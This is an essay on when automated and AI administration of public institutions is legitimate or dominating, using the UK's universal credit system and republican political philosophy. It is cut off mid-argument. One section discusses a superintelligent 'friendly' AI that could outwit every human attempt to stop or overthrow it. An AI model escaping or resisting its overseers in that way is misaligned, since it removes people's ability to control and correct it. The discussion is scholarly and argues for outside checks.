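# What would make AI administration of public institutions legitimate rather than domination

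## Automated public decisions, legitimacy and domination: the basic terms

Automated public decision-making is the use of software to apply a government's laws to particular people. Agencies use it to calculate benefits, choose whose taxes to audit and inform rulings on who stays in detention. Sometimes the software only advises an official. In an automated decision, it settles the case, for example by stopping a payment or creating a debt, without any official having judged that person's circumstances. Because public agencies can take money and liberty from people who have little choice about dealing with them, the practice raises an old question in political philosophy about when anyone holds power over others rightfully. Philosophers call rightful power legitimate, and they define domination as subjection to a power that one does not adequately control.

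### One benefit claim from statute to enforcement

Universal credit, the main benefit for people of working age in the United Kingdom, is a useful case because the government designed it to run online from the start. Statute sets who qualifies and who may decide a claim. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, a benefit decision may come from an officer of the responsible minister or from "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Nothing in the section requires that officer to look at the individual case, though a 2025 article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argued that a fully automated process with little human oversight might still breach it. Services Australia, the Australian benefits agency, cites a similar provision in Australian law.

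The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, then has to turn the statute into rules that a computer can execute, and parts of the statute start to get lost at this step. *You reap what you code* (Mears, 2024), an account of research by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, describes what happens to carers. If a claimant starts to receive carer's allowance, a separate benefit, the universal credit system automatically counts it as income and reduces the award, but does not automatically add the extra amount that universal credit pays to carers. The claimant must ask for that, even though the department already knows about the caring because it is deducting the allowance.

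The system next gathers the facts. It takes employees' earnings straight from the tax authority, but other data transfer less reliably. One woman had to contact the department every month for five months because her award still reflected a jobseeker's benefit she no longer received. Software also screens claims for possible fraud at this stage. Since about 2022, according to Counsel, a machine-learning tool called the Advances Model has given requests for advance payments a fraud risk score, and staff review those that score above a threshold.

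CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023), the full report behind Mears's article, explains that the department must then make a formal and identifiable decision on the claim. Whether software makes any of these decisions is disputed. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) records the DWP's position that automation replaces rules-based processing steps and never the decision itself, which belongs to the minister. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that the department had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, and that these had handled 44.46 million claims. The word "handled" leaves unclear whether software decided any of those claims. If software sets the amount and no official looks at it before it takes effect, the claimant has received an automated decision, whatever the department calls the steps.

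The claimant learns the result from a payment statement in an online account. If the department later changes the award, the new statement replaces the old one, so the claimant cannot compare the two. One interviewee had to use a bank statement to prove that the original payment had been different.

A claimant who disagrees with a decision must usually ask the department to look at it again, a stage called mandatory reconsideration, before appealing to the independent First-tier Tribunal. The online account has no separate function for making this request. Most claimants type it into the same journal they use to rearrange appointments, and Mears reported that officials often reply that the award is correct instead of opening the formal process.

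The last stage is enforcement. One person who had left the benefit for a new job received a letter about an overpayment of £4,000. The department had closed the claim, so the person couldn't reply through the journal, and the stated deadline for requesting a reconsideration had passed. The law allows late requests if the claimant gives a reason for the delay, but the department's notices don't mention this. Software can also collect debts. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, illustrates how this changes enforcement with the example of a car that stops working when its driver misses a lease payment. A penalty that is sure to follow affects people's choices much as a harsher one would.

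CPAG drew on interviews with 28 claimants and 13 advisers, about 50 freedom of information requests, and cases that advisers had submitted because something had gone wrong. Such evidence can establish that a fault exists and how it arises, but not how often it occurs. Mears thought that an online account could have given claimants a better record than posted letters did, and did not blame digitalisation itself.

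### Four kinds of system

"AI" covers systems that differ in ways that matter to anyone checking a decision. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes by what each allows officials and citizens to do. Four classes are enough for questions of legitimacy if we treat all systems that predict from past cases as one class.

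Programmed rules are instructions that people wrote. Examples include the steps the DWP describes as rules-based and the benefit platforms of Florida, Texas and California, whose failures typically came from rules that programmers coded wrongly. An expert with the code can in principle trace any outcome to a line of it, although this may be too difficult in practice when thousands of rules interact. Even when rules are legible, they can discriminate. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after six months' continuous unemployment looks neutral but may exclude women who have been on maternity leave.

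Statistical risk scores come from patterns in past cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can see which variables raise a score. Not even experts can do this with more complex models, so they have to test the system by watching how it behaves. The Advances Model also produces statistical risk scores, and the DWP's own analyses found statistically significant disparities in whom it picked out, by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant was part of a couple.

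Language models, which outside companies train on text, can summarise a file for an official or draft a decision. Their fluency is a hazard because a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The chatbot advised business owners, but an official who relied on the same model would have run the same risk of being misled.

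An AI agent plans and carries out several steps itself, such as gathering facts, deciding a claim and issuing a payment. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to work more like an agent, and the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI agents in government. An official can read a language model's draft before acting on it, but somebody has to watch an agent while it works and be able to stop it.

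Research has been careless about these differences. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found that 50 of them (55%) gave too little detail to identify the kind of system under study. In 41% of the papers, at least one conclusion went further than the system studied could support. A single vague description was enough to count against a paper, which pushes the figures up, but second readers could only remove such marks, not add them, which pushes the figures down. No paper studied AI agents, which may be partly because choosing papers by citations works against recent topics. If a study finds that an agency remains accountable for its chatbot because an official reads every answer, that finding does not carry over to an agent that acts across several databases while nobody reads each step.

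### A scale of decision authority

One needs to know both the kind of system and its decision authority, which is how far the system's output settles the case.

| Level | What the system does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Supplies facts, a score or a draft | An official judges the case and decides |
| 2. Proposal | Proposes an outcome, which has no effect without approval | An official approves or rejects it |
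| 3. Decision | Decides the case | Officials carry the decision out; an official or tribunal reviews it if the person objects |
| 4. Enforced decision | Decides, then pays, stops payment or collects | An official or tribunal reviews it afterwards if the person objects |
| 5. Final enforced decision | Decides and enforces | Nobody has the power to overturn it |

Levels 1 and 2 are decision support, and automated decisions begin at level 3. A universal credit award that software sets and pays is at level 4, because a tribunal can still overturn it. The Advances Model is at level 1 for the claims it flags, but it may be higher for the rest if nobody looks at them.

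A more technically sophisticated system does not necessarily have more authority. A few lines of old code can stop someone's income at level 4, while an institution's most capable language model drafts letters at level 1. The level also depends more on practice than on paperwork. If an official approves every proposal without reading it, the system is effectively at level 3.

### Legitimacy, authority and Lazar's three questions

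Legitimacy is the moral standing of rightfully exercised power, and authority is the right to exercise that power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists accept that a legitimate authority's directive gives people a reason to comply because of its source, whatever its content. If the department has authority to reclaim the £4,000 overpayment, the claimant has some reason to pay even while contesting the sum. If the demand came from a system that nobody had given the right to decide, its calculation would only be evidence about the debt.

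Whether people believe a state has the right to rule is separate from whether it has that right. A state has de facto authority when people generally obey it because enough of them think it has the right to rule, and many writers outside political philosophy call such a state legitimate on that ground alone. Surveys and experiments measure this belief, which is called perceived legitimacy. The belief can be badly mistaken. One adviser told CPAG about a woman who was missing out on around £400 a month for a nephew in her care and did not know she could claim it. She might have rated the system highly in a survey.

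Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three questions about any power: what it is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. The "what" question is about ends, such as getting money to people who need it. The "how" question is whether the powerful keep within set limits, apply known rules consistently, let people answer the case against them, and face removal if they fail. (Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for this question, a narrower sense than the one above.) The "who" question is whether they have the right to hold the power, and Lazar grounds the right to governing power in democratic authorisation. Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that members of the public can find out whether power over them meets these standards.

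Lazar argues that good results are not enough for legitimacy, because one person's power over another is already in tension with individual freedom, equality between citizens and a people's ability to govern itself. A good enough end may outweigh these objections but does not remove them. Some philosophers disagree and hold that competence alone gives a right to rule. On their view, a system that decided claims better than officials do would need nothing more to be legitimate.

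Lazar challenges them with an example. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google decided how contact-tracing apps could work on their phones, and therefore how much privacy to trade for public health. Even if they got the balance exactly right, it still seems wrong that two companies made the choice instead of the health authorities of democratic countries.

Software makes it harder to say who holds power. A program that runs preset rules is a tool, and the people who put the program in place hold the power. Lazar thinks a system may hold power itself if it has learned its own way of working and its operators cannot effectively control it.

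### Domination and the kindly master

Roman writers explained domination through the example of a slave with a kindly master. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, the philosopher Philip Pettit describes the master to Mounk as gentle and gullible, letting the slave do almost anything. The slave is still unfree, because every choice depends on the master's continued permission. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) gives a second example, in which a person finds every door open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will.

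In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice at will, or more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, penalizing it, misleading the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. So a caseworker who could stop anyone's benefit on a whim would dominate every claimant, even one who never did so. A government can dominate a whole population in the same way. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared that it kept the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. It therefore still dominated the colonists, although they no longer paid the tax. On Pettit's account, a state can tax and punish its citizens without dominating them if they share control of its power on suitably equal terms.

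Lazar rejects this account of freedom, arguing that nobody can eliminate the possibility of interference, that it would be undesirable to try, and that the risk of wrongful interference is what matters. Pettit's standard is milder than that objection suggests. It requires enough security for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which is well short of total insulation. But they still disagree about unchecked power that its holder is very unlikely to abuse. On Pettit's view, an uncontrolled benefit system would leave people unfree even if it reliably treated them well. Lazar could grant that their liberty was fairly safe, but would object on grounds of equality and self-government.

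### Four criteria

These ideas yield four criteria for judging an actual system at any level of authority. Consent means that the people subject to the system agreed to let it decide, individually or through a public act of authorisation. Contestability means that they can in practice challenge a decision, or the system behind it, and have it changed. Reversibility means that someone can undo a decision and its effects, or withdraw the system and run the service without it. Non-domination means that the people subject to the power adequately control it, however well it treats them. A system can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, if a claimant loses a home over the missing payments and later wins at the tribunal, the decision was contestable but its effects were not fully reversible, because the tribunal cannot give back the home.

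## Whether machine rule reduces or creates domination

Philosophers who share Pettit's ideal of non-domination have reached opposite conclusions about automation. Some think software frees claimants from depending on a caseworker's goodwill, while others think it puts them under a power that is harder to see and challenge. They disagree partly because they have different systems in mind and partly because they define domination differently.

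### When officials may use their judgement

For Pettit, domination is an uncontrolled power to interfere, held by an agent that can use it intentionally. An agent is someone or something that acts on beliefs and desires. A flood is not an agent, so it does not dominate a farmer it ruins. Pettit also holds that a capitalist economy does not dominate the workers whose choices it narrows, though a particular employer might.

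The agent that dominates can be a group, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit counts a group as an agent only if its members are organised to act together. A class of students could chase their professor off campus, but they don't dominate the professor, because they have no shared intention of doing so. Without this restriction, everyone would always be dominated, since a big enough crowd could overpower anybody. A benefits agency is plainly organised enough to count as an agent.

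Good intentions are not a form of control, as the example of the kindly master illustrates, and Pettit holds that only an outside check can reduce domination. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* applies the same idea to states. Pettit prefers theories on which a state is legitimate only if its will does not dominate the people living under it to theories that base legitimacy on the benefits the state brings.

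The difficulty is that laws can't apply themselves. Someone has to decide whether a vague rule covers an unusual case, and a claimant then depends on that person's judgement. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, find four conditions in Pettit's work under which such discretion is acceptable:

- People can contest the decision, and officials who abuse their power face punishment.
- The community trusts the official, by its own standards of when trust is well placed.
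- Citizens have equal influence over the laws that bind the official.
- Those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept, or at least see as relevant.

Equal influence means, roughly, equal votes in competitive elections and the ability of individuals and minorities to contest what the majority decides. Pettit doesn't think this is enough, because elected representatives bargain with one another and may strike a deal that doesn't reflect the priorities of the electorate as a whole. If representatives argue only from reasons acceptable to all, citizens gain some control over the direction of policy as well as a say in it. Citizens don't have to debate every decision themselves, as long as election campaigns, court hearings and similar contests show which reasons are acceptable to all and public bodies act on them.

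Pettit also offers two rough tests of whether the controls are working. The first, the eyeball test, is whether people can look one another in the eye. A claimant who laughs at her caseworker's jokes because she is afraid of losing her rent money cannot do that. The second, the tough-luck test, is whether someone who receives an unwelcome decision can put it down to bad luck, with no reason to see in it ill will towards her or people like her, or the special influence of the rich and well connected.

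### The case for replacing officials

Sparks and Jayaram think that discretion can leave people at an official's mercy even when all four conditions hold. In their example, citizens with equal influence let police officers search anyone under "reasonable suspicion", for reasons everyone accepts, and people can challenge a search afterwards. Because the phrase is vague, other authorities will often defer to the officer's reading of it. A person in the street then depends on what the officer chooses to do, even if the officer means well. The conditions are also hard to meet, especially the one about trust.

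Pettit could answer that a state without discretion could not enforce its laws, leaving people free to dominate one another, which would be worse. Sparks and Jayaram respond that discretion is now avoidable. Their alternative is "rule by automation", meaning any automated process that replaces official discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law. They give three reasons it should reduce domination.

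One argument is that an automated system cannot dominate anybody because it has no will or intentions, and so is not an agent in Pettit's sense. This is hard to fault as a point about definitions, at least for programmed rules. But it leaves open whether a person or department dominates claimants by using the system, and if one does, claimants have little reason to be relieved that the system itself does not.

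Another argument for machine rule is that a system applies its rules the same way every time, so decisions don't vary from one official to the next, and people can learn the rules in advance and plan their lives around them. Sparks and Jayaram add that the system must be transparent enough for people to do this. Universal credit's software treats every carer alike, but a carer who doesn't know that she must ask for the extra amount can't plan around the rule, and consistency only ensures that others face the same problem.

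The remaining reason is that nobody needs to please a machine. When software decides, a claimant's income doesn't depend on an official's mood or on whether she was humble enough. But people may still need officials to correct the decision. The woman who spent five months asking for a correction to her universal credit award needed somebody at the department to help her. She had as much reason to be deferential as she would have had with a caseworker, and perhaps more, since she couldn't see who was responsible.

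### The people behind the system

One objection is that software is a tool, so officials with discretion over how to build a system can build their own priorities into it. Every decision the system makes will then serve those priorities.

The more modest of Sparks and Jayaram's two replies is that people are better off under a general decision that officials made in advance than under a fresh decision about each person. They draw on the republican philosopher Frank Lovett, who imagines a society in which one group holds unchecked power over the rest. The others persuade it to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still benefit the powerful, but everyone else now knows what to expect and no longer has to curry favour.

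The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lovett once accepted an awkward consequence of his example: even apartheid might have ceased to be domination if officials had strictly followed its rules, though he would still have called it oppressive. Many republicans would call it domination too, because a group that writes the rules for everyone else without consulting them has kept its power over them. Lovett's example therefore supports a smaller conclusion than it might seem to, since written rules protect people from the whims of an individual official but much less from whoever writes the rules.

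Software can even strengthen the rule-writer's position. Lazar points out that automation concentrates power, in the sense that one person holds it over more people. A biased caseworker harms the claimants on one caseload, and the next caseworker may be fairer, but a biased design choice, including one made by a private vendor, affects everyone whose claim the system decides.

The more ambitious reply is that a well-controlled system does not transmit its designers' will at all. Sparks and Jayaram contrast such a system with a bank's lending algorithm. Citizens have no equal say in choosing the bank's managers, and if customers can't contest the decisions and the criteria serve only the bank, the algorithm just carries out the bankers' will. The people's representatives, or officials they delegate to, could instead set up a public system whose decisions people can contest, and its designers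 could restrict it to factors that everyone accepts as relevant. It would then be a tool of public purposes, with no agenda of its own.

But these are nearly the same conditions that Pettit sets for human officials. Both lists include contestability, equal influence and acceptable reasons, and the list for automation leaves out only trust in the person who decides the case. On this argument, the distinctive benefit of automation is that claimants no longer have to trust a caseworker, which is a real benefit where caseworkers have earned distrust. But claimants must instead trust the people who design, run and correct the system, whom they are even less likely to meet. Where the other conditions fail, automation does not in itself make up for them.

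Hamilton (2025) reads the argument similarly in *Digital Domination*. Hamilton thinks AI already dominates people through advertising and social media algorithms, but sees no conflict with Sparks and Jayaram, because they claim only that automation could reduce domination under the right conditions.

In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) argues that explanations are not enough to prevent domination. Maas gives the example of a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. They understand him better, but nothing forces him to serve their interests. Consulting the public about a system's design has the same weakness if developers can ignore the answers. Maas therefore wants legislation that gives citizens an enforceable part in decisions about public AI systems. This would provide the outside check that Pettit's theory calls for, at the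 point where designers now have the most freedom.

The right to contest a decision poses a problem for defenders of automation, because an appeal to a human tribunal brings back human discretion. Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge this and suggest that it may be a reason to automate appeals as well. If appeals stay with humans, they say, automating the initial decision still helps, because that decision affects people even if a tribunal later reverses it. But automated appeals seem to work poorly as appeals. A claimant who thinks the rules misdescribe her case gains little from a second machine that applies the same rules, and she would lose one of the few outside checks on the first.

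### Domination without a dominator

Some republicans deny that domination requires a dominating agent. Dorothea Gädeke gives the example of an armed mugger in a park who could rob men and women alike in a sexist society. Gädeke argues that he does not dominate the men, because the law would effectively punish him for attacking them and his power over them reflects no difference in standing. Women in that society are dominated even if no mugger ever enters the park, because its laws and customs give them a lower status. Vincent Chiao similarly argues that we should object to slavery because the law declares the slave to be the master's inferior, which would be wrong even apart from what it allows the master to do.

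If Gädeke and Chiao are right, removing an official's will does not remove domination. A caste system could run on rules that everyone applies with perfect consistency, and it would still mark some people as inferior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a more recent possible example, in which software in some warehouses assigns work, generates its own targets, and dismisses workers who miss them or cuts their hours. Workers typically cannot contest what the software does.

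Sparks and Jayaram reply that automation also serves equal status. An official who twists a rule in bad faith claims a power that other citizens lack. A machine may interpret a rule badly, but it has no ends of its own and so cannot act in bad faith. They also adapt an argument from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who sees an advantage in living under old laws. We have no continuing social relations with the dead legislators who made them, so those legislators cannot be our social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram say that a computer cannot be our social superior either.

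This is a good answer to worries about officials dominating citizens, but it does less about inequality among citizens, which concerns Gädeke and Chiao. An unemployment rule that looks neutral can exclude women who have been on maternity leave, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Sparks and Jayaram would have designers use only factors that everyone can accept. That helps if somebody checks how those factors affect different groups, since a factor can look acceptable until its effects are known.

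More traditional republicans reply that unjust laws and customs give agents the power to dominate but do not dominate anyone themselves. Lazar, who is not a republican, also holds that agents ultimately exercise all power and that social structures shape who has it over whom. They limit the term this way because "domination" would no longer identify a particular wrong if it covered every arrangement that leaves some people worse off. Gädeke has a similar worry about the traditional theory, which seems to imply that any strong stranger dominates any weak one.

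Both sides of this dispute give reasons to doubt that automated welfare is safe just because a machine has no will. Traditional republicans would look for a department that dominates claimants through the software, while Gädeke would look at the standing that the software's rules give to different claimants. Better control over the department may satisfy the traditional view, but Gädeke's view could require changing the rules even when the department is well controlled.

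### Systems with something like a will

Sparks and Jayaram claim that machines have no will, but they concede in a footnote that highly advanced AI might have "something equivalent to a will", a possibility they considered remote from their present concerns. The footnote is attached to a narrower point, that it makes no sense to blame or resent an automated process. (They suspect that having no one to blame is a real drawback of automation, most obviously in a criminal court.) But their central argument also assumes that machines have no will. If a system can have a will, it may be an agent, and then it could dominate people in its own right.

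The paper appeared in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and the exception now deserves more attention than a footnote. Lazar holds that a system that escapes its operators' effective control very likely holds power itself if it can substantially affect people and could do otherwise. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users. This standard is deliberately modest and doesn't require a system to be conscious or morally responsible. Pettit's standard is somewhat stricter, because a dominator has to interfere intentionally. Whether a language model has intentions is disputed, but republicans who already treat organised groups as agents can't insist that every agent have a single human mind.

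Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers the extreme case of a machine far more intelligent than any human. Sparrow argues that even a friendly machine of this kind, which many researchers hope to build, would dominate us as a kind owner dominates a pet, because it could interfere with us at will. We would then have good reason to pander to the machine, which reverses Sparks and Jayaram's point about deference.

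Sparrow also considers a machine that asks people what they want, listens to their deliberations, and then merely carries out what they have decided. This is close to what governments hope for from AI administrators. Sparrow replies that freedom also requires that citizens be able to stop a government whose reasons fail to convince them and, in the last resort, to overthrow it. They could not do this to a machine that outwitted every attempt.

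Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests Sparrow's reasoning by applying it to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in our choices, and we could not overthrow or control such a being. If Sparrow is right, we should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to reject that conclusion, which means they must give up one of the premises. Luck also notes that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a republic free of domination, though the remark may have been rhetorical. The comparison with God gives a reason to doubt that domination is always bad enough to avoid, but it does not show that a friendly machine would leave us free. Someone who objects to a kindly master could accept that the same objection applies to God.

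A model that decides benefit claims differs greatly from Sparrow's superintelligence as long as the department can overrule it and switch it off. On Pettit's theory, those checks protect people from domination only if they would work when someone tried to use them. A model's training may make it behave well, but on this theory that does not reduce domination unless someone outside the model can enforce the good behavior.

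### Rules and predictions

The claim about consistency is doubtful even for systems already in wide use. Sparks and Jayaram don't restrict their argument to any technology, and they mention machine learning systems that detect fraud. But they praise rules that citizens can know in advance, and a system that learns from past cases may not provide such rules.

In *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*, de Zwart separates systems that follow explicit rules from systems that generalise from examples, and makes three republican objections to the second kind. First, there is no common knowledge of why the system decided as it did. With a published rule, the claimant, the official and the tribunal can all know the reason, and each knows that the others know it. Second, prediction turns political choices into technical ones, so citizens stop arguing about them. Third, people cannot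 in practice meaningfully contest the result. A claimant can dispute a fact about her life or the reading of a rule, but a pattern in thousands of other people's records is much harder to dispute.

The last objection may be too strong. A tribunal can ignore a prediction and decide the case afresh on the evidence, so a claimant may still overturn the outcome even if nobody can dispute the system's reasoning. But that doesn't help people who never learn that a prediction counted against them.

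De Zwart concludes that public institutions should prefer rules to predictions, especially when the stakes are high, and sees promise in research on reducing complex models to simpler rules. But de Zwart warns that rules may fall short too, because human behaviour is so unpredictable. *Robotic Officials and Freedom as Non-Domination*, published in July 2026 in the Polish journal *Studia Politologiczne*, is a further sign that republican opinion has been moving against automation. It uses the term "algorithmic domination" for the dependence that arises when citizens face opaque systems, unequal power and few opportunities to contest decisions. Its criticism covers automated decisions in public administration generally, so it is broader than de Zwart's case against prediction.

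In *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Frost (2024) argues that officials can help protect freedom, whereas Sparks and Jayaram treat officials' discretion as a danger to it. Officials argue with one another and with elected politicians, and they build up unwritten practical knowledge. These exchanges let an administration keep track of what a divided public takes its interests to be. Frost thinks machine learning weakens this process and would do so even if engineers eliminated bias and opacity.

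Frost's argument depends on officials behaving this way, but universal credit claimants described some who answered requests for reconsideration by repeating that the award was correct. An office where staff do little more than defend the computer's answer has already lost most of what Frost wants to preserve. Still, Frost identifies a risk that Sparks and Jayaram leave out. A department where nobody judges cases any more may lose the people who would have noticed that a rule was producing absurd results.

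### Lazar's reasons for preferring other values

Lazar would not use non-domination to settle these questions. Lazar doubts that anyone could eliminate the possibility of interference, and thinks the ideal conflates several concerns that explain more when kept separate. One is individual liberty, understood as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it. Another is relational equality, which people have when they recognise one another as moral equals and live under institutions that reflect this. A third is collective self-determination, a society's ability to shape the terms of its shared life. In the later *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar makes clear that accepting even one of these values gives someone reason to be wary of power.

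Separating these concerns helps explain why republicans disagree about automation. Replacing a prejudiced caseworker with a published rule may well reduce the risk that a claimant is wronged. It does less for equality if she has no standing to question the rule, and it may set back self-determination if no elected body approved it. Sparks and Jayaram are most convincing on a person's dependence on a single official, while De Zwart is more concerned with what citizens can know and decide together, so both can be right about the same system.

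The disadvantage of Lazar's approach is that its three values can conflict, and someone then has to judge which matters most. Pettit's theory relies on a single question, whether the people living under a power control it. That is a useful question to ask a minister, though people may control only some parts of the system.

### One claim decided in three ways

Suppose a woman has taken in her nephew and claims an extra payment the law provides for any child who "normally lives" with the claimant. The boy sleeps at her flat four nights a week and at his mother's the other three.

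If a caseworker decides, he has to work out what "normally" means for this family. The claimant has reason to be polite and to hide her irritation at his questions, because his opinion of her might sway his decision. If he refuses the claim, Pettit would call the refusal tough luck, provided that a tribunal can readily reverse him, his managers punish bias, local people have good grounds to trust him, and the law itself meets Pettit's conditions. Sparks and Jayaram would say she had still spent the interview at his mercy, and that winning an appeal later wouldn't change that.

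Now suppose the department has written a program in which "normally" means five nights or more. It refuses her immediately, as it would anyone else with four. She doesn't have to win over an official, and if the department published the threshold, she knew before applying that she would be refused. But the legislature wrote "normally", and somebody in the department decided that this meant five nights. That person exercised discretion over every such family at once, probably without meeting any of them. The refusal is tough luck only if people could challenge the choice of five and it rested on reasons that families like hers could accept. If officials chose it to save money on relatives who rarely complain, she has good grounds to see a will at work against people like her. Gädeke would also ask whether the rule treats aunts and grandmothers as lesser carers, even if nobody intended it to.

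Finally, suppose a language model reads her statement and decides without a fixed threshold. It has as much discretion as the caseworker had. A bad mood won't affect its decision, but if the wording of a statement can change the outcome, she has a reason to find out which phrases work, which is another way of currying favour. If the model refuses her, she will struggle to tell whether the refusal was bad luck or part of a pattern. Its explanation may be unreliable, and it may have accepted another aunt whose nephew also stays four nights without her knowing.

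Pettit's conditions for discretion also fit the model badly. Nobody can punish it for abusing its power, and communities have had little time to develop standards for when to trust such a system. The controls would have to bind the department instead, which can instruct, correct and replace the model.

For this claim, the fixed rule has the best chance of passing Pettit's tests if someone with public authority chose the threshold openly and a tribunal can set the rule aside when it misstates the law. A caseworker may be the better choice where families' circumstances vary too much for any threshold to be sensible. The language model needs stronger outside checks than either because it has a caseworker's freedom to judge and, like the fixed rule, is applied to every claim.

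## Consent and authorisation: who gives a system the right to decide

A fixed rule about where a nephew "normally lives" can pass Pettit's tests only if somebody with public authority chose it. That authority might come from the aunt, who asked for the payment, or from her political community, acting through a statute. A department could also argue that its system needs nobody's agreement, because it gets more cases right than officials do.

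### Whether a claimant can consent

In 1690 John Locke argued that people are naturally free and equal, so no adult comes under another's command without agreeing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent to a state resembles a promise but goes further. Someone who promises to repay a loan takes on one duty, while someone who consents to a state's rule lets it place new duties on her later, many of which she can't foresee. Locke therefore set limits on consent, and held that it could never empower a ruler to "designedly impoverish" the people.

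Hardly anyone has expressly agreed to live under a state. Locke's solution was that people consent tacitly through their conduct, for instance by continuing to live in a country. The contemporary philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that conduct can amount to consent but sets demanding conditions. Everyone must understand the conduct as consent, and it must be clear how and when to consent. Consenting must be easy, and refusing must not have prohibitive consequences. Simmons concludes that states rarely have the consent they need, and so rarely have legitimate authority.

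Submitting a universal credit claim is easy, but it doesn't meet the other conditions for consent. The claimant agrees to something by submitting it, but she can't tell which steps software will decide. She can't accept the benefit and decline the software, and if she declines both she may not be able to pay her rent. David Hume illustrated why the consequences of refusing matter with the example of a man carried onto a ship against his will. He can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea, so we can't infer from his staying aboard whether he accepts the captain's authority.

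Need doesn't always invalidate consent, though. People buy health insurance because the alternative frightens them, and soldiers surrender to stay alive, yet we treat both commitments as binding. So the claimant's poverty can't be the whole objection. I think it matters more that the law already entitles her to the money.

A department that makes an existing entitlement conditional on accepting automation is much like a lifeguard on duty who demands a swimmer's watch before rescuing her. The lifeguard has not made a bargain with the swimmer, because he already owed her the rescue.

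Whether consent binds also depends on who asks for it. Simmons's model of tacit consent is a board meeting at which the chair proposes a date and nobody objects. In Lea Brilmayer's version, a window washer swings in and makes the proposal. The board's silence then commits it to nothing, because he had no standing to put the question. Defenders of Locke can answer that people with no government could accept a proposal from anyone, and create an authority that way. But a benefit claimant already has a government. When a department asks her to accept automated decisions, it relies on a right to set the terms of her claim, and she did not give it that right.

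A claimant's consent to a decision by software could carry more weight if the department offered the same benefit, at the same speed, with an official deciding. Two companies that send a contract dispute to an AI arbitrator have something close to this choice, since either could have insisted on a human. Even so, a claimant who chose the software would have consented only for herself.

Another problem with requiring everyone's consent is that people can refuse for bad reasons. A tax evader, for example, could escape a just tax by withholding consent. Functionalist philosophers conclude that a state may rule without consent where its rule is necessary for morally urgent ends, such as justice or basic order. That would allow the state to tax the evader, but it doesn't establish that any particular piece of software is necessary, since governments paid benefits for decades without it.

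### Authorisation by a political community

A democratic legislature can bind people who voted against it, so authorisation gives no individual a veto. Lazar nevertheless thinks authorisation has the structure of consent, in a more collective and institutional form. Both make otherwise wrongful acts permissible, such as driving off in a neighbour's car or taking money from a claimant's account.

Lazar infers that authorisation can fail in the same ways as consent. Consent counts for little if a person doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and a public's authorisation counts for little if the power it authorises is exercised in secret. Consent also has to be public. If you lend a friend your car while you are abroad, your neighbour has reason to stop the friend from driving away unless you or the friend can show that you agreed. And people can withdraw consent, so others need to be able to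 tell whether it still applies.

Lazar gives an example of a failed authorisation in which a town decides to appoint 100 special constables with the power to penalise people for littering. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. When one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop, you cannot tell the constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has given its constables no authority.

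Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Anyone can read the law, and Parliament can repeal it, but it is harder to say whether it amounts to informed authorisation. The word "computer" covers a language model as well as a program that adds up earnings, though nobody voting in 1998 could have had a language model in mind. Legislatures often grant powers in broad terms, and could hardly govern otherwise. But a legislator who lets officials judge what is "reasonable" can rely on a lifetime's experience of human judgement. An old statute that happens to cover a new technology gives a department a legal basis for using it, but only weak grounds for claiming that the public authorised it.

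Lazar's account also changes who has a grievance. Suppose a system with no statutory authority correctly finds that a man received £300 too much. He may have little to complain about, unless the process denied him a hearing. In Lazar's view, everyone else has a grievance, because citizens collectively have a right to determine who exercises power over them. But this does little for claimants if their fellow citizens don't mind.

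Claimants are usually a minority, and a majority could knowingly authorise a system for them that it would never accept for itself. Anna Stilz makes a related argument that democratic rule is not sufficient for legitimacy, because people also have an interest in institutions that "in some way reflect their judgments and priorities". Otherwise, large parts of their lives can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp. Stilz discounts the objections of people who refuse to acknowledge basic justice, but this clearly doesn't exclude a claimant who doesn't want software to judge her family arrangements.

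### Whether being right more often gives a right to decide

Suppose a department shows that its system gets 2% of claims wrong, while officials get 6% wrong. Joseph Raz's service conception of authority seems to favour the system, because it bases an authority's legitimacy on how well people do by following that authority.

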